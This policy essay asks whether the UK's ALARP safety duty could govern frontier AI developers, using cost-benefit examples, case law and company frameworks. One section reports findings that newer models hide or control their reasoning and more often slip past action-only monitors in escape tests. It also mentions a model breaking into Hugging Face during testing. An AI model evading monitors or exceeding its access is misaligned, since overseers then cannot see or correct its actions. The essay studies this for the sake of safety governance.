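Anthropic now goes further than the criticised framework. Its August risk report lists its own limitations, including that Anthropic's models may have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes, may recognise tests more often, and may change suddenly as they get bigger. The report states its main claims in words rather than numbers. For example, unknown, severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely", and if it exists, catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". To use the second claim in a cost test, someone would have to assign a probability to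 "somewhat likely" and then estimate how much another safeguard would raise it.

### A calculation that works

For a narrow AI system, engineers can do the whole calculation. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that classifies X-ray images of welds as sound, cracked, porous, or lacking penetration (the weld metal didn't fill the joint). The paper compares three ways of checking welds: an inspector examines every image for £350 each, the model does all the work, or the model goes first and refers an image to an inspector when it detects one of the two more serious faults.

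They first tested the model on 246 images, of which it classified 231 correctly. It was right about all 60 welds that lacked penetration. A developer might conclude that it never misses this fault, but 60 successes don't prove that. Di Francesco and colleagues use a Bayesian method, which starts from an initial assumption and updates it with the evidence. Their starting assumption has the same effect as having already seen the model give each of the four possible answers once. After 60 correct answers, the estimated chance that it will call such a weld sound is:

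1 ÷ (60 + 4) = 1 in 64

They assume that leaving this fault unrepaired costs about £97,500 on average, so the model's chance of missing it adds about £1,500 to the expected cost of each faulty weld. Repairs and other mistakes bring the total to about £4,500. Using the inspector, whom they assume to be perfect, would cost £3,350 including the repair. On the same figures, the model would become the cheaper choice for these welds only after about 270 faultless results.

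For sound welds, the order reverses. Using the model first and an inspector second costs £44 an image, compared with £350 for the inspector alone. If the three faults are equally common, this combination is the best choice overall when more than about 84.5% of the welds are sound.

They then estimate how much is worth spending on further testing. The value of testing depends on whether better information could change the decision, so it isn't always highest where the model is least certain. For a project with 100 images of welds that lack penetration, they put the spending limit at £5,107. They treat the model's risk as ALARP once further testing would cost more than its benefit. This is an ordinary cost-benefit test with no disproportion factor, so it requires less than HSE's usual test, although three of the five authors list HSE as an affiliation.

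#### Extending it to general-purpose models

Di Francesco and colleagues think their framework applies to any field in which people use models to make decisions with serious consequences. It should work for a general-purpose model that a company uses for one defined task, such as reading the same X-rays. It could also help with a filter that blocks dangerous requests, since a developer can count how many it misses. But attackers will look for the requests that get through, so the filter's error rate may be much higher in use than in testing.

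Their point about the value of testing also applies well to AI. A test has no value for the release decision, however much it costs, if the developer would release the model whatever the result.

The framework can't estimate the chance of a global catastrophe from a general-purpose model, because it needs a list of the situations the model will face and how much harm each mistake would do. It also assumes that an unreliable model does no harm if nobody uses its output, but OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face during testing, before anyone outside the company could use it.

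A developer also could not collect enough data. Showing that a failure happens less than once in a million trials takes about a million trials without one. For a yearly risk, each trial would have to represent a year of the model's use.

### Safety is getting harder to measure

Developers learn much of what they know about their models' behaviour by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two abilities that could make this reasoning less informative. One is solving problems without writing anything down, which improves as models get better at predicting text. The other is controlling what the written reasoning reveals, which can increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text from other models. OpenAI calls these imperfect proxies, but concludes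 that its models will become harder to monitor this way as they become more intelligent. It also describes monitorability as "a core pillar" of its safety cases.

Researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had predicted something similar. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, universities and non-profits to describe how AI systems might become harder to oversee. AISI then tracked the relevant properties while testing new models before release. On 2 December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

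AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that newer models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. When AISI told models to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent ones more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. AISI doesn't think other methods can fully replace visible reasoning yet.

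In the cost test, a monitor that catches fewer bad actions has a smaller benefit because it prevents less harm. If its catch rate fell from 90% to 45% (invented figures), the benefit would halve, which is a small change compared with the uncertainty in the risk itself.

The loss of information is more serious. Suppose a developer's monitor raised 200 alerts last year and 20 this year (again, invented figures). The new model may be ten times safer, or it may be better at hiding what it does. If the developer wrongly assumed the model was safer, it would lower its risk estimate, and the cost test would then let it spend less on monitoring when it needed to spend more.

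### Applying the duty without a probability

*ALARP "at a glance"* says HSE adds formal methods such as cost-benefit analysis to good practice when a situation is high-hazard, complex or novel. Frontier AI is all of these, so HSE's approach would call for more calculation in a field where calculation works badly. But the duty doesn't depend on having a number. As HSE notes, the Court of Appeal held in *Edwards* that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have, and a regulator can apply that principle without knowing exactly how great the risk is.

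Feakins and colleagues give a short example of reducing the risk that a model helps someone make a chemical or biological weapon. They note that the capability comes partly from the text used to train the model. The following version adapts their example, and all the figures in it are invented. Skilled testers make 200 attempts to get useful help with a biological weapon from each version of a model:

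| Option | Yearly cost | Successful attempts out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| A. Train the model to refuse, and filter its answers | £5 million | 24 |
| B. Option A, and remove dangerous biology texts before training | £25 million | 6 |
| C. Option B, and check the identity of anyone asking advanced biology questions | £60 million | 2 |

Safety engineers start by asking whether they can eliminate the hazard. Feakins and colleagues think the training data is too large for a developer to remove the capability completely, so the developer has to reduce the risk instead. The inspector then looks for good practice. If other leading developers already use option B, this developer needs a good reason not to.

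If they don't, the inspector can still compare the options. In the tests, B let through a quarter as many attempts as A, though the tests don't show how likely an attack is. This ratio is much easier to measure than the chance of a catastrophe, but it may not match the reduction in real attacks, since the attackers who still get through might be the most capable ones.

The inspector then presumes that the developer will adopt B and asks it to justify any refusal. The developer might show that removing the texts made the model much worse at ordinary medicine, or that it could get the same result more cheaply. It couldn't refuse merely because nobody had calculated the chance of an attack.

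If the developer says B costs too much, the backwards calculation provides a check. Suppose the attack would kill a million people. Option B costs £20 million a year more than A, so at a factor of 10 the developer would have to adopt B if it cut the yearly chance of the attack by at least:

£20 million ÷ (10 × 1 million × £2,264,000) = about 1 in 1.1 million

If option B removes three-quarters of the risk, as the tests suggest, the developer can refuse it only by arguing that the risk under option A is already below about 1 in 850,000 a year. That would be hard to argue for a model that gave its testers useful help 24 times.

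Option C is less clear. The difference between two successes and six could easily be luck, and identity checks would inconvenience legitimate researchers. More testing would be worth doing here because the result could change the decision. An attack can't be undone, so in the meantime the inspector could ask for identity checks on the most dangerous topics as a precaution. The developer can remove them later if they turn out to add nothing.

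*Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) recommends similar precautions for the most capable models. The developer would have to prove that a model was safe, using longer and more varied tests, and would release it in stages, starting in a small, tightly controlled setting.

#### The cost of doing without numbers

Qualitative judgment could also lead to the kind of overspending that Fingleton found in the nuclear industry, if an AI regulator always presumed in favour of the safer option. Each developer might add filters that block more legitimate requests but prevent very little harm. The backwards calculation can also show when a safeguard would be worth its cost only if the risk were implausibly high.

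The comparison also assumes that people know which option is safer. Feakins and colleagues mention that training a model on human feedback makes it refuse dangerous requests more often but can make it more inclined to flatter its users. Some safety training might also make a model's reasoning less revealing, if OpenAI is right about the effects of reinforcement learning. When a safeguard reduces one risk and increases another, the inspector has to judge which matters more, and even rough estimates of both risks help.

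### Do thresholds need estimates too?

Meeting a risk threshold requires a harder estimate than ALARP does. The developer has to estimate the total risk from its model, including dangers that nobody has thought of, to know whether it has met the threshold. Under ALARP, it decides on a safeguard by estimating what that safeguard would change, which it can sometimes measure.

When the possible harm is global, an ALARP duty can also keep requiring a developer to reduce risk despite a much larger error in its risk estimate. Suppose the limit is a one-in-a-million chance a year of killing everyone. A developer estimates its risk at 1 in 10 million, but the true figure is 1 in 100,000. Under the threshold, it stops reducing risk because its estimate is a tenth of the limit, even though the true risk is ten times the limit.

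Under ALARP, the developer has to consider a safeguard that would halve the risk. By the developer's own mistaken estimate, the safeguard would prevent 400 expected deaths a year, a benefit worth about £900 million. If the developer had to spend up to 10 times the benefit, its limit would be £9 billion, so it would have to buy the £500 million monitoring system if that halved the risk. To refuse, it would have to claim that its total risk was below about 1 in 180 million a year.

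The cost test is therefore fairly reliable for judging safeguards that a large company can afford, provided they work, but much less useful for deciding when a developer has done enough. If the risk were 1 in 1,000, the same calculation would require the developer to spend up to £90 trillion a year to halve it.

Capability thresholds avoid some of this, but somebody still has to decide how much capability is dangerous, which requires a view about risk. Kasirzadeh complained that Anthropic's first policy did not rigorously justify the numbers of deaths and amounts of damage it used to define a catastrophe. She also warned that several models, each below the threshold, might be dangerous together. Tests can also miss capabilities, or produce results that are unclear even to reviewers with good access. METR, for example, could say only that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning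 threshold.

An error about a capability threshold can also matter more than an error about one safeguard. A developer that wrongly decides its model is below the threshold may leave out every protection the threshold would have triggered, while a developer that underestimates the value of one filter under ALARP leaves out that filter but must still consider the rest. ALARP loses this advantage if the developer uses the same low risk estimate to reject every safeguard, so an inspector should check that estimate before the costs of individual safeguards.

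## Would the duty restrain the decision to build a more capable model?

The cost test takes the developer's plans as given. A developer could adopt every safeguard the test requires and still train a model so capable that the remaining risk is higher than before. Economists who study accident law would say that the duty governs the developer's level of care but not its level of activity.

### Careful driving and unnecessary journeys

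A driver who keeps to the speed limit may still hit a pedestrian. If he was not careless, he owes nothing in negligence, so he has no financial reason to think about pedestrians when he decides whether to make the trip. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) showed that negligence law therefore leads people to take proper precautions but to do too much of a risky activity. Under strict liability, the driver pays for the harm even if he was careful, so he has a reason to skip any trip that is worth less to him than the risk it creates.

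Suppose a developer could release up to four models (the figures are invented). Without safeguards, each would cause £60 million of expected harm. Basic safeguards cost £10 million per model and reduce that harm to £25 million. A fuller set costs £40 million per model and reduces it to £15 million. Before paying for safeguards, the developer would earn £100 million, £60 million, £30 million and £15 million from the four models. For simplicity, those earnings are also the models' total benefit to society.

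| Rule | Safeguards per model | Models released | Total expected harm | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | £10 million | 4 | £100 million | £65 million |
| Strict liability | £10 million | 2 | £50 million | £90 million |
| ALARP with a factor of 10 | £40 million | 2 | £30 million | £50 million |

Negligence doesn't require the fuller set of safeguards, which would cost another £30 million to prevent another £10 million of harm. The developer releases the third model because it earns £30 million and needs only £10 million of safeguards. The developer doesn't pay for the £25 million of harm the model causes.

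ALARP does require the fuller set, which makes the third and fourth models unprofitable. It therefore limits the developer's activity in this example, but only by making the developer spend more on safeguards. If nobody had invented the fuller set, ALARP would require only the basic safeguards, and the developer would release all four models, as it would under negligence. The duty therefore restrains a developer least when nobody knows how to make its models much safer.

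Strict liability isn't a complete answer either. Shavell's comparison leaves out the cost of running the courts, and no company could pay for a global catastrophe. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) reports that American courts generally impose strict liability only on activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, and argues that the second requirement is a mistake. A court might well call training a frontier model uncommon, since few companies do it, but it could hardly call using a chatbot uncommon.

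Amodei wants to keep liability based on fault. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as writing that companies should be responsible when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", and that liability alone can't ensure safety. Shavell's result supports the claim that liability alone isn't enough, because under a fault rule a careful developer doesn't pay for the harm it still causes. Amodei proposes separate laws to control the pace of development.

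The line between care and activity isn't fixed, though. Whatever an inspector examines when judging a company's precautions counts as care, and the company decides the rest for itself. The decision to give a model autonomy is the easiest to bring under the duty. An inspector can compare a model that acts alone with the same model when a person has to approve its riskier actions, and can ask how burdensome the approvals are. The duty can also cover decisions about wider access to some extent, since identity checks or a gradual release reduce risk without abandoning the product. Treating a smaller training run as a safeguard is much harder, because the developer would end up with a different product.

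### Can stopping be a reasonably practicable measure?

British judges have treated stopping work as one possible precaution. In *Latimer v AEC* (1953), a flood left a factory floor slippery, and the owner spread sawdust over most of it. A worker slipped on an uncovered part and argued that the factory should have closed. The House of Lords decided that the risk wasn't serious enough to justify closing it. A graver danger could have changed the decision, but the case concerned a temporary closure, not whether the factory should have existed.

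Under HSE's guidance for inspectors, when a company submits a design, HSE can reject the safety case, ask for a different option or prevent further work. But if a company could not achieve the "very essence or ethos" of its business without a particular design, HSE can't stop the business going ahead by rejecting that design. It can only ask how to reduce the design's risks. HSE expected such cases to be rare, because most businesses have several ways to achieve their purpose.

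A developer's duty would then depend on how one described its business. If its purpose is to help people with research and office work, an inspector could ask why it needs a bigger model when a smaller or more specialised one might do. The inspector couldn't ask this of a developer whose purpose is to build the most capable model in the world, so developers would naturally prefer that description. The passage goes back to guidelines from 2001 that HSE now calls "historical", so a court might not follow it.

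The duty can still stop a project indirectly. Being unable to pay for the required safeguards doesn't excuse a developer from them, so a developer that can't afford them has to abandon the model. As in the example of the four models, this works only if there are expensive safeguards to require.

A developer might also argue that the risk comes from its users' choices. In *Hampstead Heath Winter Swimming Club and Another v Corporation of London* (2005), the owner of a pond wanted to refuse unsupervised swimming because it feared liability. Mr Justice Stanley Burnton held that any risk would come from the swimmers' informed decision to swim, not from the owner's permission. *Heath Ponds Court Victory*, an account on a river-swimming website, quotes his conclusion that allowing them to swim would not be "the conduct of" the owner's undertaking under the 1974 Act.

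This gives a developer some protection when informed adults risk only their own safety, but not when someone uses a model to attack a hospital, because the patients never accepted the risk.

### The justification principle

Radiation protection addresses this gap with a requirement called justification. Under the principles of the International Commission on Radiological Protection, a practice that exposes people to radiation must do more good than harm. Only practices that meet this requirement go on to ALARA and the dose limits. For example, international safety standards treat putting radioactive material in toys or cosmetics as unjustified, however carefully the manufacturer does it.

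In Britain a minister decides whether each new type of practice is justified, and ministers have made separate decisions for different reactor designs. The government now plans to simplify the process for reactors, which seems reasonable because the benefit of nuclear electricity hardly changes from one design to the next. That argument would not apply well to frontier AI, because a model that can do its developer's research has different benefits and dangers from an earlier one that could only answer questions.

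Anthropic's Risk Reports already attempt something like justification, but the company is judging its own product, whereas a minister decides about a reactor.

Justification alone would also be a fairly weak restraint. A practice passes if its total benefits exceed its total harms, even if a safer alternative would provide most of the same benefits. Suppose today's models bring £100 billion of benefit and £20 billion of expected harm, and a more capable generation would raise these to £110 billion and £50 billion. AI as a whole would still pass, by £60 billion, although the new generation would add £30 billion of harm for £10 billion of benefit. To prevent this, a regulator would have to apply the test to each large increase in capability, and would again need estimates of harm that nobody can make reliably.

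### Is lost time a cost?

In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse weren't good enough. It had also limited internal use of one model while it improved its monitoring. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a six-week release delay that Anthropic might extend in January. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports instead that the company is delaying its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. Holding back a finished model until its filter works is a form of care, while postponing the next model's training reduces the level of activity.

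ALARP would let a developer count some of the cost of such a delay. Under HSE's rule on lost production, an oil company can't count oil still in the field after a stoppage as a cost, but an AI model goes out of date even if no one is using it.

Suppose a model would earn £50 million a week for a year, until a newer one replaced it. If a six-week delay leaves only 46 weeks of sales, the developer loses £300 million. If its next model also arrives six weeks late, it still gets a full year of sales. The delay then costs only interest, at HSE's rate of 3.5% a year:

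£2.6 billion × 3.5% × 6/52 = £10.5 million

The developer is more likely to lose the full £300 million if its rivals keep to their schedules, so competition affects the test. It is less clear whether the developer could also count a lasting loss of customers to those rivals. HSE doesn't require companies to count lost customers among the harms of an accident, so it would be odd to let a developer count them only when it argued against a safeguard. HSE also aims for a "level playing field", and if every developer owed the duty, rivals would have to wait for adequate filters too, except those in countries without the duty.

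Even a £300 million loss might not excuse the developer. With a factor of 10 and HSE's current value for preventing a death, it could refuse to wait only if the better safeguards would prevent fewer than:

£300 million ÷ (10 × £2,264,000) = 13 deaths

If the danger is that the model might kill everyone, preventing 13 expected deaths means reducing that chance by about 1 in 600 million.

ALARP gives a reason to require a delay only if the developer uses the time to produce new safeguards or knowledge, since otherwise the delay just postpones the risk. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks of more powerful ones. He thinks an extra year or two would be valuable now because current models offer an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

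### What companies promise about competitors

All three leading companies take rivals into account in their frameworks. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Before doing so, it would confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". OpenAI still called the framework its foundation in May 2026 but was rewriting it by August.

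Google DeepMind considers rivals' models when it decides whether to release a model that someone could misuse. If similarly capable models are already available with few safeguards, it reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. It may also accept security that matches what other companies apply to similar models. For models that could automate AI research, it still compares its security with other companies', but it doesn't list rivals' models among the considerations for deployment safeguards.

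Anthropic's commitments apply when its rivals are behind or careful. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise ends if Anthropic loses its lead. If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their overall level of protection, and to delay if necessary.

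Neither promise applies when one close competitor is careless, which is when Anthropic would face the most pressure to hurry. The policy says Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases too. If Anthropic relies partly on comparisons with rivals to justify going ahead when industry-wide risk is high, it must publish its analysis of the competition and describe its efforts to encourage regulation.

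#### How ALARP would treat these clauses

An inspector would reject the argument that a developer may do less because others do less. A rival's carelessness doesn't make a safeguard more expensive, and HSE warns that even a practice the whole industry follows may not be good practice.

But a rival's carelessness can make a safeguard less useful. Suppose attackers using AI cause £10 million of harm a year, and two developers could stop them by each installing a filter that costs £20 million a year. If only one does, nine in ten attackers switch to the other model, so the filter prevents £1 million of harm, a twentieth of its cost. At a factor of 10, each developer can therefore refuse the filter while the other has none. Together, the two filters would cost £40 million and prevent the whole £10 million, and that ratio of 4 is too low to justify refusing them.

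If a regulator judged each developer separately, each could excuse itself from adopting a safeguard by arguing that attackers would just use another developer's model. The regulator should instead ask what the safeguard would achieve if every company under its authority adopted it, and then require all of them to adopt it as good practice. This wouldn't work for a rival abroad, whose model attackers could still use.

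The excuse is much weaker for the risk that a developer loses control of its own model. If OpenAI monitors its agents, it prevents them from breaking into other companies' systems, whatever anyone else's agents do.

### Could a careful developer's withdrawal raise the total risk?

Developers also have a more serious argument against pausing than the wish to keep up. Anthropic says that if one company paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation hasn't arisen, but gives it as the reason for dropping its earlier promise to pause regardless of what others did.

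Suppose two developers have 100 million users each, and the careful one creates 1 unit of risk while the careless one creates 5, for a total of 6. If the careful developer withdraws, the rival's risk rises in proportion to the users it gains, reaching 10 if all 100 million move. The total rises if more than a fifth of them move.

The answer changes if the careful developer has been making its rival hurry. Suppose that without this competition, the rival would take more time and create only 4 units of risk for its first 100 million users. Total risk would then rise only if more than half of the careful developer's users moved to the rival.

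Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that this effect is real, writing that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy and that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz answers that Anthropic's example encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as safety, which does more harm than good if even the best current safety practices are inadequate.

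Nobody has measured either effect well enough to settle this. The argument is weaker against a six-week delay than against a permanent withdrawal, because few users would switch during the delay and a careful company would keep its researchers.

ALARP would probably not let a developer reject a pause on the grounds that users would switch to a competitor's more dangerous model. HSE does subtract the risks a safety measure transfers to other people from the measure's benefit, such as when an employer installs a fan that blows fumes out of the workshop and into the street. But those fumes come from the employer's own work, whereas the other model belongs to a competitor. The developer is more like the railway company in HSE's example, which can ignore the risk to passengers who switch to the roads. The duty therefore leaves out the risk from users switching models, and someone with a wider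 view than one company's inspector has to consider it.

### Possible repairs

#### An upper limit on total risk

The tolerability framework already has such a limit, which applies "irrespective of cost", according to draft HSE text that the pipeline operators' association UKOPA (2025) reproduces. A developer that couldn't reduce risk below that limit would normally have to stop, even if it had adopted every known safeguard.

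Since nobody could show which side of the limit a frontier developer was on, a government could instead limit something easier to measure, such as the computing power a company uses for AI research. CyberScoop reports that Amodei is open to this but prefers to block the training and deployment of new models until their safeguards are ready. A fixed cap would give developers no reason to make their models safer, because it would apply equally whether or not they did.

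Another possibility is to limit the speed of development. As an experiment, Anthropic won't use a new frontier model to improve future models for 14 days after training it. Parekh notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. If the most dangerous capabilities were six generations away, as he assumes for the sake of argument, the waits would add up to only 12 weeks. Even a longer wait would do little unless someone examined the model during that time and could extend the wait.

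#### A fresh demonstration at each increase in capability

Google DeepMind already does part of this. When a new version of a released model has meaningful new capabilities, the company decides whether they could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk and, if so, assesses the model again. But for models that could be misused, it requires adequate deployment safeguards only before external release, not before internal use or further development. So the check comes too late to affect the decision to train.

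Under an ALARP duty, a developer could have to show before training that the risk would be as low as reasonably practicable. It would compare the proposed model with a smaller one, a more specialised one, and its existing model with better tools, and would have to choose the least risky option unless the resulting loss was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Because every developer could claim that greater capability was the essence of its business, legislators would need to remove HSE's exception for the essence of a business or define that essence as what users get from the model.

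The duty would stop increases in capability that bring danger without much benefit. It would probably not stop an increase worth tens of billions of pounds to the developer, because the developer could count that whole sum as a cost of choosing the smaller model.

#### Separate approval to proceed

A public body that approves each large increase could consider what ALARP leaves out, including the benefits to the public, the total risk from all developers, and what foreign rivals are doing. Anthropic's policy says its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties decided which safety arguments were adequate. Amodei suggests new legislation could let the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence decide when a pause is warranted. He thinks pauses tied to safeguards would also give companies a reason to develop those safeguards faster.

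This would fill the gap better than the other two repairs because it is the only one that directly addresses whether the model should go ahead. The demonstration before training would give the public body most of the evidence it needed. The body could refuse an increase without calculating the chance of a catastrophe, though it would still need staff who understood the developer's evidence.

Developers should need this consent before training starts, as nuclear operators do before they start a reactor. If the body had to justify a pause instead, training would continue while it gathered evidence.
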